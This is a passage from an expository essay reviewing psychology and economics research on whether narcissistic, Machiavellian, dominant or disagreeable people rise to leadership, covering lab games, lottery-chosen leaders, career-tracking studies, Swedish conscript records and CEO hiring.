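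With equal chances, the players would have been expected to win about $3.33 each. The high scorers won $5.57 on average, the middle scorers $3.14 and the low scorers $1.29. The difference is very large, but it comes from seven games and $70. Christie and Geis concluded from this and other experiments that Machiavellians do best when people meet face to face, when the rules leave room to improvise, and when feelings that have nothing to do with winning distract their opponents.

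Later researchers mostly used other games. Anna Gunnthorsdottir, Kevin McCabe and Vernon Smith (2002) had one player decide whether to trust an anonymous partner with money. Partners who scored high on Machiavellianism were much less likely to reciprocate. Andrea Czibor and Tamas Bereczkei (2012) had groups of students play a game in which everyone gains if all contribute to a common pot, but each player does better by holding back. Students who scored high on Machiavellianism finished with more money.

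There is reasonable support for the idea that Machiavellians take more when they can, but it is less clear whether this makes them leaders. In the ten-dollar game, a player needs one ally for a few minutes and can drop him afterwards. A leader usually needs the support of most of a group for months, and the partner who lost money in the trust game would presumably not hand it over a second time. The games most resemble politics where a small coalition can shut everyone else out and not have to face them again.

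### When people want a dominant leader

The groups so far had no particular reason to want a tough leader. Hemant Kakkar and Niro Sivanathan, who study organizational behavior, argued in *When the appeal of a dominant leader is greater than a prestige leader* (2017) that economic uncertainty gives people one. Their three studies covered more than 140,000 people in 69 countries. Americans who lived in areas with more poverty, unemployment and vacant housing were more inclined to support a dominant candidate. In international surveys, support for a strong leader who need not bother with parliament or elections rose with unemployment. Kakkar and Sivanathan explained that people who feel unable to influence their own lives want someone forceful to do it for them.

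The samples are impressive, but areas with high unemployment differ from others in many ways, including education and trust in government. Wanting a leader who can ignore parliament also differs somewhat from wanting one who intimidates people, since some respondents may just think their parliament is useless.

Experiments can deal with the first problem by asking different participants to imagine different situations. Lasse Laustsen and colleagues did this with about 5,000 people in 25 countries. Participants who imagined a conflict with another country preferred more dominant leaders than those who imagined peace. This supports the general idea that threat makes dominance attractive, but the study tested the threat of war, not economic threat. The Amsterdam psychologists similarly reported that people were more willing to pick a narcissistic leader in uncertain circumstances, even though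 they could see the narcissist's faults.

If these findings are right, how strongly contests favor power-seekers depends on the circumstances. The same electorate might prefer a respected candidate in a calm year and a domineering one after a bank collapse. A domineering candidate elected in a crisis doesn't have to leave office when it ends.

Uncertainty may affect the candidates as well. *Leadership and the dark triad of personality* reports three experiments, with 141, 238 and 602 participants, on how people respond to feeling unsure about who they are. Those who scored high on the Dark Triad reacted to the distress of this uncertainty with more hostility toward others, which made them more motivated to lead. In three further studies of followers (surveys of 58 and 87 people and an experiment with 189), people who were uncertain about themselves gave more support to leaders with psychopathic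 traits.

The experiments on motivation are unusual because they address self-selection. The leaderless discussion leaves this out because the researcher assigns everyone to a group, including people who would never have applied. But a hostile person who suddenly wants to be in charge still has to persuade others, and it isn't obvious that hostility helps. The combined score also makes it impossible to tell which of the three traits is responsible for the result.

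### After the first impression

Most of these experiments last about an hour or less. Participants arrive without a bad reputation in the group, can't ask anyone's former colleagues about them, and leave before they can see whether a leader keeps promises. This should help people who make a good first impression, so an early advantage may disappear once people know each other.

Delroy Paulhus (1998) had students meet in small discussion groups once a week for seven weeks. Some of them had inflated views of themselves, which he measured partly with a narcissism questionnaire. The other members found these students agreeable, well adjusted and competent after the first meeting, but rated them negatively after the seventh. However, Paulhus was studying general impressions, and people sometimes follow a leader they dislike, as Cheng's groups did.

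Ong, Roberts and colleagues (2016), in *The Leader Ship Is Sinking*, tracked leadership ratings in groups of strangers, with 112 people in all. Narcissistic people got higher ratings at first, but the advantage was gone after some weeks. It had come from behavior that looked inspiring, such as presenting an attractive vision and encouraging others, and the effect of this behavior did not last. In a second study, where group members already knew each other, narcissists had no advantage at the start and later got worse ratings than other people. This suggests that the advantage depends on how well people know the narcissist, not merely on how long a task has been going on.

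In *The Leader Ship was destined to sink*, Ong, Roberts and colleagues (2022) followed another 96 students through a 12-week course. The students worked in 22 groups of four or five, which competed in quizzes and number puzzles for small cash prizes. They rated one another four times. The table gives the correlation between each quality and leadership ratings from the same week.

| Week | Narcissism | Dominance | Prestige |
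|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| 7 | −0.05 | −0.14 | 0.58 |
| 10 | −0.07 | 0.12 | 0.66 |

In their main analysis, which allows for sex and for differences between groups, the relation between narcissism and leadership fell from 0.21 to −0.15. Only the first of the four values was clearly different from zero, but the decline is probably real, because it is more than twice its standard error (a measure of how much such a figure varies by chance). In week 2, narcissists seemed both more domineering and more worthy of respect than others. The respect faded first, and they still seemed somewhat domineering in week 7, but by then dominance no longer helped anyone to be seen as a leader.

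The exact figures are uncertain because there were so few groups. The advantage disappeared even though the weekly tasks lasted only minutes. However, these groups could stop following someone without penalty.

The previous section described student project teams that lost patience with their domineering members. That study, *On the dynamics of social hierarchy* by Redhead, Cheng and colleagues, also found that respected members gained influence over the 16 weeks, and that influential members then gained more respect. This could help a narcissist keep an early lead. If a group gives him influence in the first week because he sounds competent, some members may later respect him because he has it. The narcissism results above suggest that this doesn't usually happen, at least in student groups. Redhead and colleagues expect dominance to keep working in other settings, such as groups that accept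 aggression, groups at war, and organizations that give someone official power to reward and punish.

The timing may also differ between men and women. *Dominance benefits men and prestige benefits women in social influence* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes research in which dominance at first helped men more and prestige helped women more, but the differences evened out over time. Cheng and colleagues had found no difference between the sexes, but each of their groups was all male or all female, so no member could treat a domineering man differently from a domineering woman.

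These results rule out a simple extrapolation from the laboratory to the top of an organization. If a narcissist's advantage disappears within two months, a correlation of 0.16 among strangers is little help in predicting who will be running a team after three years. Narcissists can still rise, though, because the people who come to know them best often don't choose the leader. Ong and colleagues point out that superiors now pick most leaders in organizations. A manager's team sees him every day, but a senior executive may see him for only an hour a month, mainly in meetings where he is trying to impress. The executive's opinion could then stay close to a first impression for years.

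Changing jobs could have the same effect. Brunell and colleagues expect narcissists to become leaders quickly and often, to fail after a while, and to try again somewhere else. A manager who moves to a new department every 18 months keeps meeting people who don't know him yet. If he leaves before his colleagues' opinion of him affects his evaluations, each move can be a promotion, even if every team he led would have voted against him by the end.

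## Experiments that assign leadership at random

When a narcissist takes over a discussion among strangers, we can't see how the group would have done under someone else. Choosing leaders by lottery lets researchers compare similar groups under different leaders. It also isolates the effect of holding the position, because leaders and followers are alike on average at the start. If other groups choose their leaders through a contest, comparing the two kinds of groups shows how the contest helps or harms them.

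A contest may pick different people than a lottery does, but winning can also change how the winner behaves and how others treat him. A researcher can separate these two effects by drawing a leader at random and telling the group that he earned the position.

### Managers who wanted the job

*How Do You Identify a Good Manager?* (Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues, 2025) compared people who were eager to manage with people who got the job by chance. At a laboratory at the University of Essex, 555 participants, most of them graduate students, worked in teams of one manager and two workers. Each team had eight minutes to solve numerical, spatial and verbal problems. The team's score was the lowest of its three subject scores, so extra points in a stronger subject did not raise it. Managers decided who worked on what. They could see the team's score but not which subject was lowest, so they had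 to keep asking the workers.

Beforehand, all participants rated from 1 to 10 how much they wanted to be the manager. In 20 sessions the most eager people got the job, and in the other 19 people got it by lottery. Managers and workers both earned £33 on average.

Most managers led four different teams. The researchers predicted each team's score from how well its members had solved similar problems alone:

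team score = a × manager's own skill + b × workers' skill + remainder.

A manager's contribution is the average difference between his teams' actual and predicted scores. One team can beat its prediction by luck, but a manager whose teams keep doing so is probably managing them well. A manager one standard deviation better than average raised a team's score by 0.22 standard deviations, nearly as much as workers one standard deviation more skilled (0.27).

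Teams with eager managers scored 0.13 standard deviations lower than teams whose managers were chosen by lottery. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.27 to +0.02, so there may be no real difference. The interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the 728 team results as independent although they come from only 186 managers. The experiment is stronger evidence that eager managers have no large advantage than that they are worse.

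Eager people were also more overconfident about how well they had managed, by 0.41 standard deviations. Among the managers who got the job through eagerness, those who rated their own social skills highest did worse on a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes and got less out of their teams. Among managers chosen by lottery, such self-ratings were almost unrelated to performance. Intelligence and skill at a game about assigning workers to tasks did predict good management in the lottery group. Weidmann and colleagues estimated that managers chosen by that game would be 0.7 standard deviations better than those chosen by eagerness, though the estimate relies on only about 30 people.

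Wanting to manage two strangers for a quarter of an hour is a poor measure of a power-seeking personality, especially since the instructions told people to choose the role that best fitted their skills. The participants who were eager to manage differed mainly in being more extraverted, more willing to take risks, and more often male. Disagreeable men also wanted the job more than agreeable men, by half a point on the ten-point scale for each standard deviation of lower agreeableness, but women showed no such difference. The researchers did not measure narcissism or the other dark traits. Self-selection in this experiment brought in bold and overconfident people, but it is unclear whether they particularly enjoyed control.

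### Leaders chosen by the alphabet

In *Inspecting the emperor's clothes*, Haslam, McGarty and colleagues (1998) asked small groups of Australian students to imagine being stranded somewhere inhospitable and to rank items by their importance for survival. Marsh (2008) describes the procedure in *Perceived Random Leader Selection in Work Groups*. In the first experiment, with 188 students, some groups were led by the member who scored highest on a ten-question self-rating of leadership skills, some agreed on a leader themselves, and the rest were led by the member whose surname came first in the alphabet. The groups with alphabetical leaders came closest to the experts' ranking. In the second experiment, with 167 students, groups with an alphabetical leader also did better than groups with no leader. The researchers then asked other people to guess the outcome, and none guessed correctly,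 according to a summary by Martin (2003).

Haslam and colleagues suggested that singling out the "best" member weakens a group's sense of unity, and that the chosen leader may assert his superiority at the others' expense. An experiment by Henningsen and colleagues (2004), which Marsh also describes, supports the first suggestion. Every group's leader was chosen alphabetically, but half the groups were told that the leader had the best credentials. Those groups felt less united and were more likely to go against the leader's view, even when the leader had information pointing to the right answer. Since the same sort of people led in both conditions, the difference must come from what the groups believed about their leaders. Some of the 1998 result may therefore be unrelated to the kind of person a selection procedure picks.

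The task may also have favored weak leadership. The experts in the 1998 study valued items that keep people alive until help arrives, such as a tent, over a map or compass. If most people first think of walking to safety, a leader who confidently pushes that plan does harm.

*(Un)easy Lies the Head That Wears the Crown* (Ahuja, Srivastava and colleagues, 2019), a later study from Delhi, repeated the design with 119 women in 21 groups. It scored each group's ranking of 15 items by its distance from the experts' ranking, where 0 is perfect agreement and 112 is the reverse order. The average error was 82.3 with random leaders, 87.0 with leaders picked by questionnaire and 86.2 with no leader. Shuffling the items would give an average error of about 75, so all three kinds of groups did worse than chance, which shows how badly intuition can do on such tasks. The advantage of random leaders was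 statistically significant only because the analysis counted each group's score once for every member. With seven groups per condition, the 4.7-point difference between random leaders and those picked by questionnaire is about the size of its standard error.

On other tasks, randomly chosen leaders have done worse. Ahuja and colleagues cite an experiment by Brandts and colleagues (2014) in which elected leaders improved their groups' results more than randomly chosen ones. In an older experiment by Goldman and Fraas (1965), leaders chosen for their ability at the task did best and elected leaders came second. A contest seems to help when it measures something the job requires. A questionnaire about one's own leadership skills may not measure that.

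### Contests, lotteries and selfish leaders

A leader who performs well can still take too much for himself. Berger, Osterloh and colleagues (2020), in *How to prevent leadership hubris?*, tested whether the way leaders are chosen affects how much they take. In Zurich, 864 students in groups of six took a general-knowledge quiz. In 48 groups the best scorer became leader, in 48 a lottery chose among all six, and in 48 a lottery chose among the top three scorers. The leader then picked one of four ways to divide money.

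| Leader's share | Each of five followers | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 210 | 210 | 1,260 |
| 220 | 190 | 1,170 |
| 270 | 130 | 920 |
| 370 | 10 | 420 |

A unit was worth about 11 cents. Compared with an equal split, the most selfish choice gave the leader about $18 more and each follower $22 less. Ninety percent of the groups had favored the equal split before they knew who would lead.

Berger and colleagues predicted that winning a contest would confirm overconfident people's belief that they are exceptional and lead them to take more for themselves. They counted leaders who overestimated their own quiz scores as overconfident. The next table shows how many leaders made one of the two most selfish choices.

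| | Contest | Lottery among all six | Lottery among the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident leaders | 11 of 28 | 6 of 17 | 3 of 25 |
| Other leaders | 4 of 20 | 8 of 31 | 10 of 23 |
| All leaders | 15 of 48 | 14 of 48 | 13 of 48 |

The overconfident leaders behaved as predicted, with selfish choices at rates of 42%, 32% and 10%, as estimated with the researchers' statistical model. But the other leaders were more selfish after a lottery than after a contest. The two changes nearly canceled out, so a follower who cared only about his money had almost no reason to prefer the lottery.

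The first row is also hard to interpret because the researchers asked leaders to estimate their scores after telling them that they would lead. Leaders who had just learned that they beat five other people had good reason to raise their estimates. This may be part of why 28 contest winners counted as overconfident but only 17 leaders from the full lottery did. The lottery might have reduced overconfidence. If so, the "overconfident" leaders in the different columns are different sorts of people, and differences in their choices can't be attributed to the lottery alone.

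The bottom row doesn't have this problem. In it, 29% of leaders who got the position by chance took a selfish option, compared with 31% of those who won it. Selection therefore explains almost none of the selfishness in this experiment. That is unsurprising, since the contest tested general knowledge, which has little to do with greed. A contest in charming a committee might give a different result, but nobody has yet compared one with a lottery.

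### Lotteries as a remedy

Berger and colleagues took the idea of a lottery among three candidates from the University of Basel. Influential families there had been interfering in the appointment of professors, and in 1718 a new law required a lottery among up to three qualified candidates. Classical Athens drew its council, judges and magistrates by lot, and Venice alternated lotteries with votes when choosing its doge. These governments mainly wanted to stop powerful families from monopolizing office. *Mit Losglück zum Manager* ("Becoming a Manager by the Luck of the Draw"; Rost, Osterloh and colleagues, 2021) proposed that companies could also choose top executives by lot. Rost, Osterloh and colleagues expected most readers to object that this would select lucky fools.

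A lottery among finalists avoids incompetent leaders because the finalists have already been selected for traits that help people win. For the same reason, it does little to keep out power-seekers, especially when the pool is large. By the formula for selection intensity, the best of six candidates is about 1.3 standard deviations above average on whatever the contest rewards, and a random pick from the top three is 0.7 above. With six candidates, the lottery therefore cuts the effect of selection nearly in half, on competence and on any other trait that helps people win. With 1,000 candidates, the figures are 3.2 and 3.0, so if narcissism helps people become finalists, the average winner will be almost as narcissistic as without the lottery.

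A lottery among everyone removes this selection completely, but the leaders it picks are, on average, no more competent than the rest of the group. In the Zurich quiz, contest winners answered about seven more questions correctly than their followers, while leaders drawn by lot from the top three answered about three and a half more. An organization could exclude incompetent candidates and then draw from everyone left, which would work well for posts that many people can fill.

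If people must apply to enter the draw, they still select themselves, but a lottery may change who applies. Berger, Osterloh and Rost (2020), in *Focal random selection closes the gender gap in competitiveness*, found that women became about as willing as men to compete when the selection included a random element. A lottery might also encourage modest people, or able people who dislike campaigning, to apply. It would not deter someone who badly wants power, since he loses nothing by entering. Only compulsory service, as with juries, brings in people who would never apply.

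### What power does to people

In Zurich, more than a quarter of the leaders chosen by lottery took a selfish option. Power may have changed them, or they may have been just as selfish before but had no opportunity to act on it. Researchers can learn more by varying how much power leaders have.

Samuel Bendahan, Christian Zehnder, François Pralong and John Antonakis assigned leadership at random in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), which introduced the kind of payout game later used in Zurich. Leaders could pay themselves more by choosing options that reduced the group's total earnings. The first experiment, with 478 participants, varied the number of followers and the number of payout options. Leaders took more for themselves when they had more followers or more payout options. The second experiment, with 240 participants, followed leaders over repeated decisions.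 Those who scored high on honesty behaved better at the beginning, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of having more power. Selfish choices were most common among leaders with both a lot of power and high testosterone at the start.

The researchers assigned power, so the experiment is solid evidence that more power led to more selfish choices in this game. They only measured testosterone, so its apparent effect may be due to other differences between people. The honesty result matters more for choosing leaders because it suggests that a character test before appointment predicts early conduct better than later conduct. But the leaders may have changed less than it appears. A longer list of options gives greedy people more to choose from, and over several rounds everyone learns that nobody punishes the leader. Selfish behavior that depends on opportunity should stop when the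 opportunity ends, whereas a lasting change in personality would still show after the leader has stepped down.

Power can also make people more responsible, because people in charge know that an emergency is their problem. Baumeister, Chesner and colleagues (1988), in *Who's in Charge Here?*, staged a choking fit during a group task. Participants they had designated as leaders were quite likely to help, while designated subordinates generally did nothing.

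Several better-known findings about power have not replicated. In 2010, Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap reported from a study of 42 people that standing or sitting in an expansive posture for two minutes raised testosterone and made people more willing to gamble. Eva Ranehill and colleagues (2015) repeated the study with 200 people and found that they felt more powerful, but their hormones and their gambling did not change. Carney later said that she no longer believed in the effect. In another popular experiment, people recalled a time when they had power, which supposedly made them more likely to overlook that others lacked information they had. Charles Ebersole and colleagues (2016) repeated it at 20 universities and found practically no effect.

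The Stanford Prison Experiment of 1971 is the most famous experiment said to show that holding office corrupts people. Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned students to be guards or prisoners and stopped the experiment after six days because guards had become abusive. Recordings later showed that his staff had urged the guards to be tough. Alex Haslam, who led the alphabetical-leader study, and Stephen Reicher ran another simulated prison for the BBC, in which the guards were uneasy about using their authority and the prisoners overthrew them. The University of Queensland's profile *Professor Alex Haslam* describes the result as a challenge to the idea that roles alone produce tyranny. Being assigned a role evidently isn't enough to make someone a tyrant, although control over other people's money does tempt a fair number of people to misuse it.

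### Students and presidents

A student who can take $18 from people he will never deal with again is in a very different position from a president, but some of these experiments have been linked to real careers. Weidmann and colleagues found LinkedIn data for 73 of their managers, whose average age was 27.5. Those who had managed one standard deviation better in the laboratory received 0.16 more promotions a year, compared with an average of 0.25. Among store managers at a South American grocery chain, scores on the task-assignment game that had predicted good management in the laboratory also predicted store performance. These results suggest that eight-minute tasks can measure management skill and that employers reward some of that skill. They don't show that eager people are worse managers in real companies, and the study deliberately focused on middle managers.

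Laboratory experiments could overstate or understate the effect of holding office. A chief executive has auditors, a board and a reputation to protect, so he may restrain himself more than a student whom nobody can punish. But he also has years to get used to being obeyed, whereas the Zurich sessions lasted 45 minutes. The experiments probably understate the effect of selection, because their contests picked one person in three or one in six. That gives a selection intensity of about 1.1 to 1.3, compared with 3.4 for one in 1,000. A trait that hardly distinguishes the winners of a laboratory contest could therefore still be noticeably more common at the top of a large company.

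Researchers can't assign presidencies at random, but very close elections come near to doing so. Candidates who win by a few dozen votes are, on average, much like those who lose by the same margin. If both groups took personality tests before the election and again four years later, a difference in how they changed on average would be an effect of office. Researchers couldn't use this comparison to study self-selection, because both groups chose to run. Cameron Anderson and colleagues started earlier in people's lives, with personality scores from students whose careers they later followed.

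## Studies that follow people through their careers

*People with disagreeable personalities* (Anderson, Sharps and colleagues, 2020) reports a study of undergraduates and business master's students from three American universities. The students had filled in personality questionnaires for extra course credit between 1999 and 2008. In 2018, an average of 14 years later, the researchers wrote to them and asked about their jobs.

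In the first study, 457 former students rated statements such as "I have influence over important decisions" and "I can punish or reward subordinates". They also gave their level in their company's hierarchy, which the researchers divided by the number of levels. The researchers combined the three measures into a power score. In the second study, of 214 other former students, two to four coworkers also rated each participant's influence. The table shows the difference in power, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation difference in each trait, with 95% confidence intervals.

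| Trait as a student | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreeableness | 0.045 (−0.04 to 0.14) | 0.020 (−0.12 to 0.15) |
| Extraversion | 0.252 (0.16 to 0.34) | 0.24 (0.11 to 0.37) |

Students who were outgoing and assertive had more power later in their careers. Disagreeable students ended up with about as much power as agreeable ones. This was true of men and women, in large and small organizations, and of both new arrivals and people who had stayed for years.

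The same was true of people who changed jobs often, so disagreeable people don't seem to rise by moving on before their colleagues recognize what they are like. Anderson and colleagues also checked whether moderately disagreeable people do best, since very agreeable people might let others exploit them. The first study found weak evidence of this, but the second found none.

When the two studies are pooled, the estimated effect of disagreeableness is about 0.04, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.11. This rules out a large advantage but not quite a correlation of 0.1, which by the selection formula would double the share of very disagreeable people among the top one in 1,000.

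Anderson and colleagues also point out that nasty people reached powerful positions just as often as nice ones. This is not very reassuring, because disagreeable bosses do a lot of harm, and organizations that chose their leaders well would put fewer of them in charge than chance would.

### Aggression and generosity

In the second study, participants and their coworkers also described how the participants behaved at work. The next table shows how each kind of behavior correlated with power and with the two traits measured 14 years earlier.

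| Behavior at work | Power | Disagreeableness | Extraversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive (intimidates others) | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Political (builds alliances with influential people) | 0.49 | −0.09 | 0.37 |
| Generous (cares about others' well-being) | 0.36 | −0.23 | 0.21 |
| Competent (is highly effective at the job) | 0.45 | −0.11 | 0.28 |

All four kinds of behavior were associated with having more power, and extraverts did more of all of them. Disagreeable people were more aggressive but less generous. Anderson and colleagues estimated that each standard deviation of disagreeableness raised power by 0.114 standard deviations through aggression and lowered it by 0.156 through lack of generosity, so the two effects roughly canceled out.

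So aggression did seem to help people gain power. By the study's estimates, among equally generous people, those one standard deviation more aggressive had about half a standard deviation more power. Disagreeable people mostly lost this advantage because they treated everyone badly. Someone who frightens his rivals but looks after his allies should do much better, and a calculating person can presumably learn to do that. Building alliances, the behavior most closely tied to power, was unrelated to disagreeableness. The study is therefore better evidence about ordinary disagreeable people than about those who pursue power patiently and strategically.

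This explanation is less certain than the main result because the researchers measured behavior and power at the same time and mostly from the same people. Having power may have caused some of the behavior, since a manager who can fire people is more intimidating than one who can't and has more favors to hand out.

Anderson and colleagues had participants rate how harsh, selfish and aggressive their workplace was, and found no reliable advantage for disagreeable people even in the most combative workplaces. Emily Reynolds, a writer for the British Psychological Society, suggested in her account of the research that if a lack of generosity holds disagreeable people back, they should do better where nobody values generosity. The first study's results do not rule this out. The estimated effect of disagreeableness was 0.05 in an average workplace and about 0.12 in one that was a standard deviation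 more combative. That difference could easily be chance, and it was smaller in the second study.

### How far the null result reaches

In the first study, only 32.5% of the people the researchers reached took part. Those who answered had the same average personality as those who didn't, which makes bias less likely. But the study would still miss the people it was designed to find if disagreeable people with a lot of power are especially unlikely to do a favor for researchers at their old university. The response rate for the second study is unknown because the researchers emailed 3,187 addresses, many of which no longer worked, and stopped once they had enough participants.

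The first study measured power only by self-report, and people may exaggerate their power. In the second study, participants' ratings of their own power in their department correlated 0.67 with their coworkers' ratings and were no higher on average. Leaving out the self-ratings didn't change the findings, so exaggeration is largely ruled out as an explanation there. However, participants chose which coworkers to nominate as raters, and someone who bullied coworkers would probably not nominate them.

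A more serious limit is that few of these people can have been near the top, since their average age was about 38. A random sample of 457 people would most likely include nobody from the top one in 1,000, although graduates of selective universities are more likely to reach that level. The study mostly compares middle managers with their colleagues. If disagreeableness helps only in the last round or two of promotion before the top job, this sample couldn't show it.

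Palaiou and Furnham (2015) compared the personality tests of 138 chief executives with those of almost 8,000 other employees of British companies. The chief executives were, if anything, more agreeable. But the tests were self-descriptions, and the chief executives already had the job when they took them.

Anderson told Medical Xpress (2020) that the findings don't directly apply to elections, where power works differently, though he expected disagreeable politicians to have trouble keeping allies.

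Anderson and colleagues suggest that nasty chief executives may have become nasty because they had power. Their own data offer little support for this. When they measured personality again in 2018, the people with more power were still no more disagreeable than the others. If power had made them nastier, they should have scored higher. Power might still change how people treat subordinates without changing how they describe themselves in a questionnaire.

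### Chief executives who got there early

Disagreeableness covers only part of a power-seeking personality. Narcissists can be charming, and their ambition may matter more than how they treat people. Rovelli and Curnis (2020), in *The perks of narcissism*, gave a narcissism questionnaire to 172 Italian chief executives and reconstructed their careers. The more narcissistic ones had reached the post sooner. Ellwood (2021), in *Narcissists make their way to CEO positions faster than their counterparts*, reports that at any given point in their careers, one standard deviation more narcissism went with a 29% higher likelihood of appointment. This association was about the same in family firms and other firms.

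Rovelli and Curnis concluded that boards favor narcissists, but they studied only people who had become chief executives, so they couldn't compare them with people who hadn't. Suppose that 1,000 narcissistic and 1,000 modest young managers start work in the same year. Ten of the narcissists become chief executives, at an average age of 42, and 20 of the modest managers do, at an average age of 48. Researchers who surveyed only these 30 chief executives would find that the narcissists had risen faster, but not that modest managers were twice as likely to become chief executives. This could happen if narcissists seek senior jobs early, and those who fail in them are no longer considered for chief executive.

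The timing of the questionnaire is also a problem, because someone appointed at 38 has usually been in charge for longer by the time they answer it than someone appointed at 55. According to ScienceAlert, Rovelli and Curnis acknowledge that "experiences of power might, to a certain extent, stimulate narcissism". If so, the executives who rose early would be more narcissistic when they filled in the questionnaire, even if they had started out no more so than the others.

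Barbara Nevicka and Constantine Sedikides avoided part of this difficulty by studying employees who were still waiting for promotion. In *Employee narcissism and promotability prospects* (2021), they asked supervisors from a range of organizations to rate how promotable their employees were, in samples of 166 and 128 employees. Narcissists might get good ratings because they promote themselves to the boss or because they behave as if they already had power. The second explanation fit better. According to PsyPost's *Narcissists are more likely to gain power at work*, narcissistic employees act as though they have more power in the group, and supervisors notice. This fits the suspicion that narcissists keep their advantage with superiors after losing it with teammates. However, a rating is only a forecast of promotion, and a supervisor who likes an employee's manner may reconsider after looking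 at the results.

### Early careers and the Dark Triad

Spurk, Keller and Hirschi (2016), in *Do bad guys get ahead or fall behind?*, separated the three dark traits in a sample of 793 Germans in the early years of their careers in private industry. The traits pointed in different directions:

- Narcissistic employees earned more.
- Machiavellian employees were more likely to hold a leadership position, and they were more satisfied with their careers.
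- Employees high in psychopathy did worse on salary, leadership and satisfaction.

The Machiavellianism result fits the alliance result in Anderson's second study, since a person who deliberately manipulates others can be pleasant when it is useful. Combining the traits into a single Dark Triad score would have hidden these differences.

Spurk and colleagues estimated the effect of each trait with the other two held constant. Machiavellianism and psychopathy overlap a great deal, and removing the shared part from psychopathy leaves mostly recklessness. The researchers also held working hours constant, which hides part of narcissists' advantage if they get ahead by working longer. They measured traits and careers at the same time, so the Machiavellians may have become more cynical after they became managers.

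*Aspects of psychopathic personality relate to lower subjective and objective professional success* (Eisenbarth et al., 2021) examined psychopathic traits separately and looked at careers again one year later. Bold people felt more successful, and impulsive people felt less successful. Coldhearted people were objectively less successful, even after the researchers allowed for age, sex and education. They seem to fall behind at the start of their careers, which does not support the claim that leaders resemble maximizers. Some may catch up later.

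Company records avoid the problem of self-reported success. *Longitudinal Effects of Employees' Big Five Personality Traits on Internal Promotions* (Kordsmeyer, Speer and colleagues, 2024) followed 1,774 employees of a multinational wholesaler, which promoted 343 of them. Conscientious people were more likely to be promoted and neurotic people less likely. As in Anderson's studies, agreeableness as a whole made no clear difference, but neither did extraversion. Some narrower components of both traits did make a difference.

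*Personality Traits and Career Success* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did find an advantage for extraverts and a disadvantage for neurotic people in the personnel records of a business services firm. But supervisors with more extraverted subordinates did not perform better. The firm may have been promoting people for being noticeable. Similarly, the eager managers in the Essex experiment were more extraverted but did not get better results from their teams.

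### Swedish conscripts who became executives and politicians

All these samples are too small to include many people from the very top, but the Swedish army's archives are large enough. Until recently Sweden called up nearly all young men, and at about 18 they spent two days taking tests. *Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) matched the test results of 1.3 million men to company records and found that 26,000 of them had later run companies.

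The tests included a written examination of reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding. A psychologist also interviewed each man and rated his social maturity, energy, intensity and emotional stability. Adams and colleagues call this rating noncognitive ability. Men who were outgoing, independent, persistent and willing to take responsibility received high ratings. A strong wish to serve in the army did not help a man's rating and could count against him.

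The median chief executive of a large company had scored higher than 92% of all men in the interview and 83% in the written test, and was taller than 74% of them. About one man in 9,000 in these records ran a company of that size, and these men had averaged nearly 1.2 standard deviations above other men in the interview. By the selection formula, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3 between the interview rating and getting to the top. This is a strong selection effect, several times that of disagreeableness in Anderson's studies.

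Even so, these scores were not enough to identify the future leaders. About 18,000 men in corporate management had a better combination of interview rating, test score and height than the median chief executive of a large company. That is more than 100 men for every chief executive of a large company. Something else determined which of them became chief executives, and it could have been luck, family connections, a taste for power or many other things that the army did not record.

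*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) used the same archives to study everyone who ran for Swedish municipal councils or the national parliament between 1982 and 2010. Army psychologists had given a leadership score to conscripts who scored average or better on the written test. On average, candidates who failed to win a seat scored only slightly above the population, council members scored higher, and mayors and members of parliament scored higher still. Mayors scored 0.7 standard deviations above other men, the same as the chief executives of companies with 25 to 250 employees.

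The difference was not mainly due to privileged families. The gap in leadership scores between elected politicians and their brothers, who had grown up in the same homes, was 78% as large as the gap between politicians and the population.

Swedish members of parliament scored 0.84 standard deviations above average in intelligence, or about 13 IQ points, which is more than the slight advantage Grace reported for elected representatives. But Swedish academic economists and political scientists did better than mayors on the written test and had among the lowest leadership scores of any group Dal Bó and colleagues studied, which is consistent with Patel's remark that the physicists are not running the world.

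Swedish politicians had earned more than average before they took office, although high earners have a reason to stay out of politics in Caselli and Morelli's model. This doesn't necessarily refute the model, since a Swedish mayor's salary is in the top 5% of earnings. But salary doesn't explain why ordinary council members serve. Their earning power was also well above average, and they do the work in their spare time for small payments per meeting. Dal Bó and colleagues think they care about policy or enjoy the company of others who do. Some may just enjoy having a say over their neighbors, and the records don't show who has which motive.

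In the Swedish results, people who stood for election without success were nearly typical of the population, so most of the difference arose later, when parties decided whom to place high on their lists and whom to make mayor. Voters can support an individual candidate, but this seldom changes who gets in. At least for these traits, being chosen by others mattered more than deciding to run. But someone who wants to be mayor has to keep working for it, so wanting power may still affect who is chosen at the later stages.

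None of the army's tests measured narcissism, Machiavellianism, psychopathy or the desire for power. A conscientious 18-year-old who looks after his friends could get a high interview rating, but so could a calm, energetic one who likes giving orders and is clever enough to hide it from a psychologist. Adams and colleagues mention a later study of successful applicants to the Swedish military academy, who were more extraverted and emotionally stable than a comparison group but no more or less agreeable. So agreeableness may matter little in the army's idea of a leader. The archives show that people who reach the top differed from others long before they had power, and that the differences include real strengths, but they can't show whether a wish for control was one of the differences.

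### Whom boards consider and whom they hire

Chief executives are selected in at least two stages, because someone must become a candidate before a board can choose him. *Are CEOs Different?* (Kaplan and Sorensen, 2021) compares the stages using 2,603 assessments by ghSMART, a consulting firm that companies and investors hire to vet executives. An interviewer spends four hours asking a candidate about his life from childhood on, then grades him on 30 characteristics.

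Some candidates were respectful, listened well and took criticism, while others were fast, aggressive and quick to hold people accountable. Candidates for chief executive leaned more toward the aggressive type than candidates for other top jobs, and they were more charismatic. Among people assessed for other positions, those who resembled candidates for chief executive were more likely to become chief executives later, usually at companies where ghSMART was not involved.

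Boards then favored the respectful type instead. In the 2017 working paper, a candidate for chief executive who was one standard deviation further toward that type was 17.9% more likely to get the job. A candidate one standard deviation higher in general ability was 24.8% more likely to get it. Kaplan and Sorensen think boards favor the respectful type too much, because their earlier research found that the forceful type went on to be more successful.

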